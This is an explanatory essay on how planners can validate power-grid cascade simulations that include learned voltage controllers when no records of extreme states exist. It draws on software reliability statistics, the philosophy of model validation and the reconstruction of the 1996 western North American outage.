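# Validating infrastructure simulations of learned controllers when no data from extreme states exist

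## What does it mean to validate a simulation that contains a learned controller?

A cascade simulation is a computer model of how one failure in a power grid, or in another infrastructure network, leads to further failures. Grid planners run these simulations before they approve a new plant or operating rule, since they cannot deliberately black out a region as a test. The simulation has to include both the network's physics and the equipment that acts on the network automatically, such as protective relays and the software inside solar and battery plants. For decades engineers wrote the rules in that software by hand. Some newer controllers, called learned controllers, got their rules from training on recorded data or in simulation.

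In a hypothetical case, one vendor has sold the same learned voltage controller to forty solar and battery plants in one region. A planner must say whether a line fault during a heatwave could start a cascade there. The planner has years of records of ordinary hot days and ordinary faults. But the region has never had this fault, in this heat, with these controllers running, so the planner has no past event to compare the prediction with.

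### Checking the program and checking the prediction

In a cascade, earlier failures help to cause later ones. The IEEE working group definition given in PS-Wiki's *Cascading Outage* includes sequences that stop before any customer loses power, as well as famous blackouts such as those in the Northeast in 1965 and 2003. Cascades usually spread through overloaded lines. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can steer electricity from one generator to one customer, so when a line drops out, its power moves to the remaining lines and may overload them. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground. An operator or relay then switches it off, and the power moves again. Cascades are hard to simulate, which an IEEE task force attributed to the wide range of time scales and the huge number of possible interactions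 in *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (2008).

Verification checks whether a program solves its equations and applies its rules correctly. For example, if two identical parallel lines share 100 megawatts, each carries 50, so a program that outputs 60 and 40 has a bug. Validation checks how well the simulation represents the real system for a stated use, including whether the real lines are identical. Unlike validation, tuning adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches known data. The context of use is the specific question the simulation has to answer and the decision that depends on it.

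A heating network at a German research factory illustrates tuning, validation and context of use. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran the network's two combined heat and power units, gas boiler and heat store. Engineers first tuned a simulation of the network to real measurements. In a two-day validation run, the simulated totals were within 6% of the measured figure for electrical energy and within 5% for gas.

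The simulation was misleading about the decision at stake, which was whether to prefer the learned controller to the existing hand-written rules. Over ninety simulated days, the learned controller cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and the rules cost 8.8. Over three real days, the learned controller cost 8.6 cents and the rules cost 8.3. The real runs were short and started from different conditions, so the cost difference may be noise. The temperature results are harder to dismiss. On the study's measure, the rules fell short of the target temperature by 1.1 kelvin both in simulation and in the real network, while the learned controller's shortfall rose from 0.9 kelvin in simulation to 3.5 in the real network.

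So the model had passed a test of energy totals, but the decision depended on something else. After tuning, several parameters were at the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues read as a sign of remaining model error or faulty measurement. This happened without any extreme conditions. The factory had plenty of sensors, and the old rules took over whenever the temperature left set limits.

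Medical device regulators already tie a model's credibility to its purpose. Slides from the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, paraphrase a 2018 mechanical engineering standard that defines credibility as trust in a model's predictive capability, based on all available evidence. The context of use sets the model's role and scope. The slides exclude standalone data-driven models and cover only the first-principles parts of hybrid models. Similar guidance for the planner's problem would cover the network equations but not the forty controllers.

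### What training settles and what it leaves open

Grid researchers mostly train controllers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each time step the controller receives a state, for instance the voltages at several points on the network. It returns an action, such as a new voltage set point. A simulator then works out the next state and a reward, a number that is high when voltages stay inside the safe band. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network with a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. Training changes θ so as to raise the expected total reward:

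J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E stands for an average over the situations that come up during training. A state that never comes up adds nothing to J, so training never corrects what the controller does in it. The neural network still returns an action for that state, because it returns an output for any input. Two versions of the forty-plant controller could therefore earn identical scores and do opposite things at a voltage that never came up in training. Engineers call a state off-distribution when it is unlike the conditions of training.

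A hand-written "droop" rule injects reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that holds voltage up) in proportion to how far the voltage has fallen, up to the inverter's limit. Suppose the learned controller was trained on voltages between 90% and 110% of normal, and the heatwave fault pulls them down to 60%. Anyone can work out from the droop rule what it will do at 60%. An engineer who has the learned controller's code can compute its output for any one input, but cannot check every input, because twenty measurements at ten levels each make 10²⁰ combinations. Hand-written code can also behave unexpectedly, but an engineer can at least inspect the lines that apply to a given case.

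A good test score can reveal little about the rule a controller has learned. In an early experiment, Diao, Wang and colleagues trained a voltage controller called Grid Mind in massive offline simulations (*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They tested it on a standard model grid of 14 buses (junctions where lines, generators and loads meet), across tens of thousands of scenarios, and reported promising performance. A later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), reported that the controller had learned two sets of voltage set points that worked for every scenario. That may have been a sensible solution to the test, but it makes the controller's success across so many scenarios much weaker evidence than it appears, because a deeper voltage dip might require a different set.

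Adding more faults to the training helps up to a point, but the controller then learns from the simulator's version of extreme states. If the vendor's simulator gets the physics of a deep voltage dip wrong, the controller learns to handle the wrong dip. If the planner's simulator has the same error, the controller will look excellent there too. According to the summary of experience so far in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), learned grid controllers do well in nominal conditions but often break under rare contingencies, shifted conditions or unfamiliar grid layouts.

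### Getting the controller into the simulation

A planner can represent the forty controllers by running their actual code. Given the same inputs, the code returns the same outputs as the real device, which removes one large source of error. But the simulation still has to supply realistic inputs. A real plant filters its voltage measurement, delays it slightly and clips it at the limits of the sensor's range, so a simulation that feeds in a clean, instant voltage tests the controller on signals it will never receive. The simulation also has to use the version of the code installed at each plant, because the region could have three different versions running if the vendor has retrained the controller twice and some plants skipped an update.

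More often the vendor will provide a black-box model, compiled code that the planner can run but not read. The planner can test it on different inputs but has to trust that it matches the product in the field. There is a long-running dispute over what else vendors should disclose with the model. Vendors outside the electricity sector withhold information too. Lademann and colleagues complain that makers of heating equipment often provide no detailed information on local control logic.

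The remaining choice is a simplified stand-in, a short formula or small model fitted to the controller's known responses. Studies of a whole region often need one because detailed models are slow. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model, for example, calculates voltage and current waveforms in steps of microseconds, which takes a lot of computing for a sizeable network. A stand-in is most accurate where there were data to fit. Suppose it tracks the learned controller closely between 95% and 105% of normal voltage. At 60%, the stand-in is extrapolating from its fit and the controller from its training, and there is no reason to expect their responses to agree.

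### Why the records run out

Records of past extreme states would be the most natural way to settle such doubts, but few exist, partly because operators are good at preventing those states. Van der Sar and colleagues list operators' standing duties as keeping lines within thermal limits, keeping voltage in a safe range and balancing generation against load. When operators succeed, there is no extreme state to record. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), who worked with European grid operators, note in *RL2Grid* that real operators try to prevent lines from overheating "at all costs". Data on overheated lines therefore come from the cases where those efforts failed. Statistically, the remaining years of normal operation can prove less than one might hope.

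Even when an extreme state occurs, instruments can fail to record it. The current transformers that measure large currents have iron cores, which can saturate under a heavy fault current and make the reading too low when the true value is highest. A meter that stores five-minute averages will not show a voltage dip that lasts a tenth of a second. A substation that loses power may also lose the link that carries its data. Even under calm conditions in the factory heating network, Lademann and colleagues count inaccurate and malfunctioning sensors among the routine obstacles.

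The blackouts named in PS-Wiki's entry run from 1965 to 2011, so none of them involved a controller from the 2020s. Such events can still test a model's network equations and, to some extent, its treatment of relays and operators, but they cannot show how the forty plants would have behaved. Waiting for newer events does not solve the problem either. Lademann and colleagues point out that changes to an energy system may force repeated retraining, and a retrained controller follows a new rule that has no operating history.

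### The links of a cascade prediction

To judge whether a particular fault could start a cascade, the planner has to get several things right, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The planner first chooses the temperature, the hour, the line affected, and the plants down for repair. Heat increases demand from air conditioners and, at the same time, reduces how much power a line can carry before it sags and causes some inverters to cut their output to protect their electronics. A scenario that combines heatwave demand with the line ratings of a mild day describes conditions that cannot occur together.

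The next part is the network's physics. The fault pulls voltage down across the region within milliseconds, a relay disconnects the line, and the power it carried shifts to neighbouring lines. This is the best understood part of the problem, and the equations are old. But the data that go into them, such as how motors and air conditioners draw power at low voltage, are often poor.

The controller responds within a fraction of a second. The forty plants are inverter-based resources, which connect to the grid through software-controlled power electronics and have no heavy spinning generator to steady them. All forty run the same policy and measure nearly the same dip, so if the policy is wrong for that dip, it is wrong at every plant at once. If each plant were producing 100 megawatts, a shared mistake could remove 4,000 megawatts from the grid. If the controllers came from forty different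 makers, at least some of their errors would probably cancel out.

Protection equipment responds to the conditions that the physics and the controllers together produce. Relays may disconnect more lines. Each plant also has ride-through settings, which determine whether it stays connected during a disturbance, and a voltage that stays low slightly too long can trip a plant whose controller was working properly. Operators act last, usually minutes later. They may disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied, or they may face a screen full of alarms and do the wrong thing.

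These links feed back into one another. The controllers' response changes the voltage, which changes what the relays measure, and a relay that opens changes the voltage for the controllers again. Uncertainty also accumulates across the links. If the planner is 90% sure of each of the five links, and the possible errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is a rough estimate, because the errors are unlikely to be independent and a mistake in one link may not change the final answer. Two mistakes can also offset each other, so a tuned model can reproduce one past blackout and still be wrong about the next. Calling the whole simulation "validated" would hide these problems. The planner needs to know which link has the weakest support, and here it is most likely the controller.

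### Where learned controllers are running in 2026

Whether any such controllers are in use depends on what one counts, and the label "AI" is too vague to identify them. For example, China Daily (2025) reported that State Grid Jiaxing, a Chinese utility, had launched an AI dispatch system, which could be a forecasting tool, an adviser or a controller. INL's *A.I. Analyses*, a survey of grid software by Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, carries a disclaimer that its entries reflect vendor claims, which may overstate capabilities and which the laboratory has not tested. The same caution applies to any count of deployments.

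Much of the work is still in research benchmarks, which are simulated grids with standard tasks and scores. RL2Grid, a prominent one, builds on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. A controller must keep a grid running for a simulated month, in five-minute steps, by switching equipment or changing generator output. The score is the share of the month that the grid survives. In the 2025 results, the best standard algorithm scored 0.99 on the 14-bus grid, helped by a hand-written rule to do nothing while lines are below 95% of capacity. On the larger grids in the main results, of 36 and 118 buses, nothing scored above 0.29. These are reference scores for ordinary algorithms with 48 hours of computing, so better methods may well beat them.

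The benchmark's design matters more to the planner than the scores. The data are synthetic, and a run ends as soon as demand goes unmet or part of the grid splits off, which is about the point where a study of cascades would begin. Marchesini and colleagues call the benchmark only a first step towards deployment. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes a task closer to the case of the forty plants, in which six controllable loads must keep every bus on a local network between 94% and 106% of normal voltage. But it checks the voltage only once per half-hour slot, and a line fault is over in well under a second, so even a perfect score would be no evidence about ride-through.

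AI tools that advise human operators are well past benchmark testing. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the system, reports that the California grid operator uses AI agents to review planned outages. Each night the agents review more than 500 outage requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers keep final authority. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, likewise describes machine learning as support that gives operators recommendations. Argonne National Laboratory describes GridMind the same way. GridMind is a language-model assistant that has little in common with the 2019 voltage controller of the same name. In a cascade simulation, tools like these belong in the operator link, because a person decides whether to act on their output. They could still do harm there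 if a tired operator accepts a bad recommendation.

Live closed-loop control, in which the controller's output goes straight to equipment, is rarer and harder to confirm. The factory heating network is a clear but small case. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning pilot on the public grid in Xinchang County, eastern China. On 12 June 2026, as solar output surged, the system issued commands to halt hydropower units and automatically adjusted the operating mode of five local lines. The report describes the response as instant but does not mention whether a dispatcher approved the commands. Even if nobody did, the system was performing dispatch, which is slower than holding voltage through a fault.

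The nearest real parallel to the forty plants may be in Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese manufacturer Envision completed a cluster of battery sites with 12.8 gigawatt-hours of storage at the end of 2025. ESS News' *World’s largest AI-powered 12.8 GWh battery storage cluster comes online in China* (2026) reports the company's description of "grid-forming agents" that work alongside trading agents. Grid-forming means the batteries set the local voltage themselves instead of following the grid's. The article does not say that the fast voltage control was learned, and that control may well be conventional code under a learned trading layer. Before the largest site entered service, it passed three cycles of charging and discharging at rated power and a 72-hour trial run, which are tests of normal operation. The forty-plant case goes somewhat beyond what these reports document, although one vendor's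 software already runs across many large plants in one region.

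## How much can years of normal operation prove about extreme states?

Say the planner's region has gone 20 years without a cascade, the last three of them with the learned controllers in place. The vendor may well offer that record as evidence. To work out what it is worth, label each year by the most severe state, s, that the grid reached in it. The chance of a cascade in a year is then a sum over states:

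P(cascade) = Σₛ P(s) × P(cascade | s)

Here P(s) is the chance that s is the year's worst state, and P(cascade | s) is the chance that a year whose worst state is s includes a cascade.

A record of 20 years without a cascade limits the whole sum, but it can leave a single term almost unconstrained. Suppose the heatwave fault is the worst state in one year out of 200, and the learned controllers would turn it into a cascade every time. That term is 0.005 × 1 = 0.005. The chance of 20 years passing without the heatwave fault is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, so controllers that are certain to fail in that state would probably leave the same record as perfect ones.

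Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, write the same kind of sum for software, with types of input in place of grid states. They use it to explain why a stress test can support a claim about ordinary service. The test includes more of the difficult inputs but doesn't change the chance of failure on each type, so the software should fail no more often in service than it did in the test. The planner has the opposite problem, because the data come from normal operation and the claim is about extreme states.

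### The rule of three

A standard shortcut gives the limit on the whole sum. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of an event. The chance of no events at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

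If each year is a trial, 20 event-free years give an upper bound of about 0.15 cascades a year, or one every seven years. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 years, the planner would need about 3,000 event-free years, and public electricity supply is less than 150 years old. For the heatwave fault alone, the upper bound on P(cascade | s) is 0.15/P(s) = 0.15/0.005 = 30, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. The record constrains P(cascade | s) only for states that are the worst of the year more often than about once in seven years.

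Higher confidence requires more operation without failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) report in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that software must handle 4,602 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failure to support 99% confidence that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

The vendor could count plant-years instead of years to get a larger sample. Forty plants over three years make 120 plant-years, which would give a bound of 0.025 failures per plant-year if each were an independent trial. They are nowhere near independent, because the plants share one policy and the same weather. If none of the plants has been through a deep voltage dip, forty of them provide no more information about such dips than a single plant would.

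The rule also assumes that p stays the same, which fails whenever the grid or the controller changes. Replacing a coal plant with batteries can alter how often a state occurs, and retraining the controllers can alter what happens in it. Salako and colleagues note that under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. On that reading, the region's first 17 years do not count because the learned controllers were absent. Three clean years give an exact upper bound of 63% a year, and the next retraining would restart the count.

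Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, since a small change rarely ruins a system. They let the old version's record count to the extent that an assessor can justify confidence that the new version is no worse. That confidence is easiest to justify when the change has a known effect, such as an added safety device that can only reduce the set of dangerous failures. It is harder to justify for retraining, which can shift every adjustable number in the network at once.

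A clean record can also hide failures if the relevant data weren't logged. If the controllers responded wrongly to several moderate dips, but an operator or a neighbouring generator compensated each time, a log of blackouts would not include these errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found a related problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. When logs recorded a failure but not its type, even cautious assessments could be dangerously optimistic. For the forty plants, records of the voltage and the controller's output during each dip would be far more useful than a count of years without incident.

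### Why more testing does not easily fill the gap

Software engineers faced this problem long before learned controllers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour mission had to be one in a billion. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

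Two common ways around the limits of operating data have not helped much. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the remaining bugs are the ones that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. A voltage dip deeper than any in the usual training data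 could well be one of them, so buying controllers from forty vendors would give less protection than multiplying their separate failure rates suggests.

The planner's target of 1 in 1,000 years is far less strict than one in a billion, but it is out of reach because the trials are so slow. Simulation can speed them up. Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days if a program receives one input a month instead of ten a second, and each test takes a tenth of a second. A deep voltage dip is also a rare input. If each simulation took a minute, the planner could run 3,000 heatwave faults in about two days. If none led to a cascade, the rule of three would this time bound the right term, putting P(cascade | s) below about 1 in 1,000.

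But the bound would apply only to simulated faults, and more runs cannot correct an error in the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they revisited their argument after two decades. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the procedure for deciding which tests passed could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

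### What prior evidence can add

Nobody judges a controller by its clean record alone. An assessor may also know how the vendor trained and checked it, and how similar products have performed. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the record. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini showed how little the record contributes when the prior is close to complete ignorance. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is

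t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Twenty years without a failure therefore give only even odds of another twenty. An assessor needs much stronger prior beliefs to claim much more, and very few people can write down a full prior distribution that they could defend.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Bishop and colleagues, an expert makes one statement: "I am 1 − x confident that the chance of failure on a demand is no more than y." The method then looks for the most pessimistic distribution that fits the statement. Before any testing, that distribution puts probability 1 − x exactly at y and the remaining x at certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

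(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The doubt x usually contributes most of the overall failure probability. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 before any testing, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that it is 1 in 10,000 or lower. Strigini (2025) made the same point in a workshop talk, with a milder assumption about how likely failure is if the expert is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that the failure probability is 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, the overall probability is about 1 in 1,000.

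The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls quickly as failure-free demands accumulate. The table gives Bishop and colleagues' calculations of this chance for an expert whose claim is y = 0.0005.

| Failure-free demands | Expert 90% confident at the start | Expert 99% confident at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

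Fifty demands remove most of the initial doubt. Further demands never bring the figure below the 0.0005 in the expert's statement, unless the expert also assigns some probability to the software having no faults.

This answers the 1993 papers for systems that face their demands regularly. For the forty plants, only deep voltage dips in a heatwave count as demands, and there have been none, so the planner is still in the top row of the table. An engineer who is 90% confident in the controllers has to accept a chance of failure of about 10%. Pooling all voltage dips would move the planner down the table, but only by assuming that failure is as likely in a shallow dip as in a deep one. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-relevant machine-learning components, avoids that kind of pooling by keeping a separate failure probability for each situation. Applied here, it would show that the estimate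 for the heatwave fault is still based on prior belief.

A later version of the method estimates confidence in safety over a limited period ahead. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, start from the prior probability that a system has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 82%, three years of safe operation support 95% confidence that the next three will also be safe. If it is 92%, the same three years support 95% confidence in the next fifteen. These results suit a cautious rollout, where each period of safe use justifies the next.

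Justifying the 82% is difficult. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of faultlessness is plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for vehicle control functions that depend on machine learning, which undermines the established ways of checking software. A simple safety monitor is a better candidate. For the forty plants, the monitor could be a few lines of hand-written code that override the policy when voltage leaves the trained range. The method also requires future conditions to resemble past ones, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter. A record heatwave after three quiet years would also violate this requirement.

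A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They also cite earlier results in which small departures from independence between trials had a large effect on the assessment.

### The tested range and the range of use

Models are supposed to predict things that have not happened yet, so a gap in the region's records does not by itself make a model untrustworthy. How far a planner can trust a model depends on how close the conditions in which it has been tested come to those in which the planner will use it. Physical laws have been tested in far more conditions than one region's history contains. Engineers have checked Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how currents and voltages add up in a circuit, in laboratories and on grids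 all over the world, including during faults. Those tests cover dips to 60%, even though this region has never recorded one.

The policy has no such outside support, and many different policies fit the same training data. Suppose a droop rule injects reactive power equal to 2d times the plant's rating, where d is the fractional drop in voltage, but training produces a policy that uses 2d − 20d³ instead. At 90% of normal voltage, the edge of the training range, the rule injects 0.20 of the rating and the policy 0.18. The difference is even smaller closer to normal voltage, so it would barely affect the training score. At 60%, the rule injects 0.80, while the policy absorbs 0.48 and lowers the voltage further, a reversal that cannot be predicted from data in the training range.

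Bridge builders can often extrapolate because they know which quantity causes the stress and how the structure responds as that quantity rises. A bridge built for twice the expected load should cope with the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software normally has neither an identifiable stress nor a smooth response to it. Its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. A neural network's output may vary smoothly with voltage, as the cubic formula's does, but it can still change in the wrong direction.

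Physical models can also be unsafe to extrapolate. The laws may still hold while their parameters change, as when a transformer core saturates. Grid models also contain parts fitted to data, and a load formula tuned on small voltage dips calls for as much caution as the learned policy.

### Can anyone validate such a model?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) would reject the planner's project from the start. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, they argue that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system. By verification they mean showing that the model is true, which is far more than checking its code. Natural systems are never closed, so influences left out of the model can always affect the outcome. Model results are also non-unique, because different models can produce the same output. A true model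 would match the data, but it is a logical fallacy to infer that a model is true because it matches. They conclude that agreement with observation gives partial confirmation at most, and that models are mainly useful as aids to thinking.

Hydrologists also argued over whether models can be validated. *Ground-water models* (1993) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that one can invalidate a model but never validate it, and adds that the word "valid" misleads the public. In ecology, Rykiel (1996) found some authors who called validation essential and others who called it impossible.

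The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A false or incomplete model can be good enough for one use and useless for another, and people can test whether it is adequate for each use. Engineers similarly define validation as always being for a stated use.

A power grid is partly engineered, and its wiring is far better known than the structure of an aquifer. But it is still open in the sense Oreskes and colleagues mean, because weather, customers, operators and vendors' software updates all act on it from outside. Their argument about non-uniqueness applies even more closely. The formulas 2d and 2d − 20d³ fit the same ordinary records almost equally well but predict opposite behaviour in the heatwave fault. The 1994 argument is right on this point, and no quantity of ordinary records will resolve the ambiguity.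 It is less useful as general guidance, because it applies just as much to a forecast of power flows on a normal July afternoon, which planners have good reason to trust.

Parker's approach separates those cases by judging the simulation for each purpose. The planner's simulation may be adequate for predicting flows on that July afternoon, because planners can check it against many similar afternoons. It may also be adequate for finding dangerous scenarios to investigate, since a false alarm leads only to some extra study. Nobody has shown that it is adequate for certifying that the heatwave fault has less than a 1% chance of starting a cascade. Parker's approach does not supply that evidence, and someone still has to find out how the controllers respond to a deep dip.

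Sometimes a planner can change the purpose so that less depends on the unknown part. The builders of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, originally needed its protection software to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be made. After the reactor was licensed, realistic testing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

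The planner could try something similar by simulating the heatwave fault with all forty plants behaving as badly as their hardware allows. The worst behavior may be absorbing reactive power, which would pull the voltage down further than disconnecting would. If the region survives, the simulation can support approval for that fault without an accurate model of the policy, as long as the network and load models are good enough at low voltage.

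## How well have cascade models matched real blackouts?

The worst-case test of the forty plants still depends on how well the simulation represents the network and its loads at very low voltage. The region has no records of such conditions, but engineers have compared cascade simulations with recordings of blackouts elsewhere. In two of the most detailed comparisons, the model matched the recordings only after its builders changed it.

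### Ways to check a cascade model

*Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek et al., 2016), written by an IEEE working group, reviews the available checks. The most basic is an internal check, in which engineers ask whether the model's assumptions suit its purpose. For example, a study of overloads needs a model that calculates power flows rather than an abstract map on which failures simply spread to neighbouring points. No internal check can be complete, because modelling every cascade mechanism in detail would take too much computing. Each extra mechanism also brings new assumptions about how equipment behaves in rarely observed conditions.

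Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see whether the result changes. Suppose the planner doubles the assumed delay in the forty controllers. Measuring the real delay isn't urgent if the simulated blackout stays the same size, but someone should measure it if the blackout triples. The method identifies which inputs matter, but not their true values.

Engineers can also compare two tools by giving both the same triggering faults and counting how many of the later outages appear in both. The working group describes an Italian study that compared a fast cascade simulator with a detailed dynamic model of the national high-voltage grid, using a large set of faults in both peak and night-time conditions. The results matched well in the early stages, when slow overloads caused most of the damage, but not in the later stages, when many other mechanisms were involved. Agreement is also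 weaker evidence when the tools share parts, because two programs that load the same black-box model of a controller will share any error in it.

The remaining checks use real blackouts. Engineers can replay one blackout and compare the simulated sequence of events with the recorded one, or simulate thousands of cascades and compare their statistics with those of many past blackouts.

### Why an exact replay is neither necessary nor sufficient

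Bialek and colleagues consider an exact match with a real blackout too strict a standard because cascades depend on so many thresholds. Suppose a relay disconnects a line at 1,000 amperes, and one good model calculates a current of 998 amperes while another calculates 1,002. The results differ by less than half a percent, but the line stays connected in the first model and disconnects in the second. The two cascades diverge from then on, so a sound model can miss the exact sequence. Real grids are just as sensitive, and similar faults can have different outcomes on different days.

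A model can also reproduce a blackout's sequence of events and still be unsound. To get every step right, engineers typically have to tune thresholds and settings, such as the current at which a hot line sags into a tree. The working group saw no clear evidence that this tuning consistently leads to better decisions about other cascades. Outsiders can seldom check this, because complete data from past cascades rarely become public.

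The group suggests a looser test for single events, in which an experienced engineer judges whether the simulated sequence is plausible. This works for overloaded lines, which engineers have seen many times, but it would work less well for the forty plants because no engineer has seen a learned controller go through a deep voltage dip.

### The western outage of August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Three engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, tried to reproduce the event in simulation. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) gives an unusually frank account of how badly their first attempt went.

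The trouble began at 15:42, when a line carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged close to a tree and flashed over. Its power moved to other lines and voltages fell. Five minutes later two parallel lines failed, one because of a faulty relay and the other because it had sagged into a tree. At about the same time, malfunctioning protection began switching off thirteen generating units at the McNary hydro plant, one after another. Power began to swing between the north and south of the grid about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary unit switched off, the main lines to California disconnected.

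Damping describes how quickly such swings die away. A playground swing that nobody pushes has positive damping, so each swing is smaller than the last. At zero damping the swings stay the same size. With negative damping they grow, because something in the system pushes at the wrong moment in every cycle. Engineers usually state damping as a ratio, ζ, and for small values each swing is about

e^(−2πζ)

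times the size of the one before. At 8% damping each swing is about 60% as large as the last. At −8% it is about 65% larger.

Kosterev and colleagues started the simulation from the measured conditions just before the final sequence and fed in the recorded trips. They used the standard database, which western utilities had assembled from their own plant data. The simulated grid was stable and well damped. Its voltages did not decay, and its frequency dip after the McNary trips was only 60% as deep as the real one. A planner who had tested this sequence in advance would have concluded that the grid would survive.

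The engineers then made five changes:

- They replaced the model of the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles. The old version had two terminals and oversimplified controls. The new one had four terminals and included a control mode that takes over when the sending end can no longer hold its current.
- They added automatic generation control, which raises output at selected plants to restore frequency and scheduled exports. Studies of this kind normally left it out.
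- They blocked the speed governors on large steam plants. The database had these plants raising their output soon after frequency fell, but in practice many take minutes to respond.
- They added the voltage controls of plants on the lower Columbia River, including limiters and plants that held a fixed power factor when the grid needed voltage support.
- They replaced the simple load model for the Northwest and Canada with a mixture that included motors, because the day was hot and people were running air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

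Four of the five changes concern controls. With all five in place, the simulation came close to the recording.

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated frequency and damping |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After generation control raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

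In the last stage, the real swings grew by about 61% per cycle and the simulated ones by about 49%. The gap may be within the measurement uncertainty. In a discussion printed with the paper, John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory put the damping at the end of the real oscillations at −6.3%, which is closer to the simulation than to Kosterev and colleagues' figure.

The match covers only part of the blackout. The McNary trips were inputs, so the model did not have to predict them. Kosterev and colleagues also end their study when the lines to California disconnect, and treat the cascade that followed as out of scope. They reproduced the instability that broke up the grid, which was what they needed to choose reinforcements.

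### A second model that also fitted

Three engineers at Powertech Labs, Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur, objected in the same printed discussion. They had also reproduced the growing oscillations, but with different changes to the model. They kept a simplified model of the DC line and used no motor loads. Their main change was to let more of the load draw constant power regardless of voltage. With generation control added, this reduced the damping from 8.1% in the standard model to −3.2%.

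Although both models reproduced the growing oscillations, the two groups also recommended different repairs. Powertech's engineers blamed the western grid's long-known tendency to oscillate, and found that they could stop the oscillations by retuning stabilisers at three plants in southern California. Kosterev and colleagues blamed a badly stressed grid that was short of voltage support, and found that adding a set of capacitors, some of them at John Day, could have prevented the outage. In Powertech's model, a capacitor at John Day barely helped, moving the damping from −3.2% to −2.7%.

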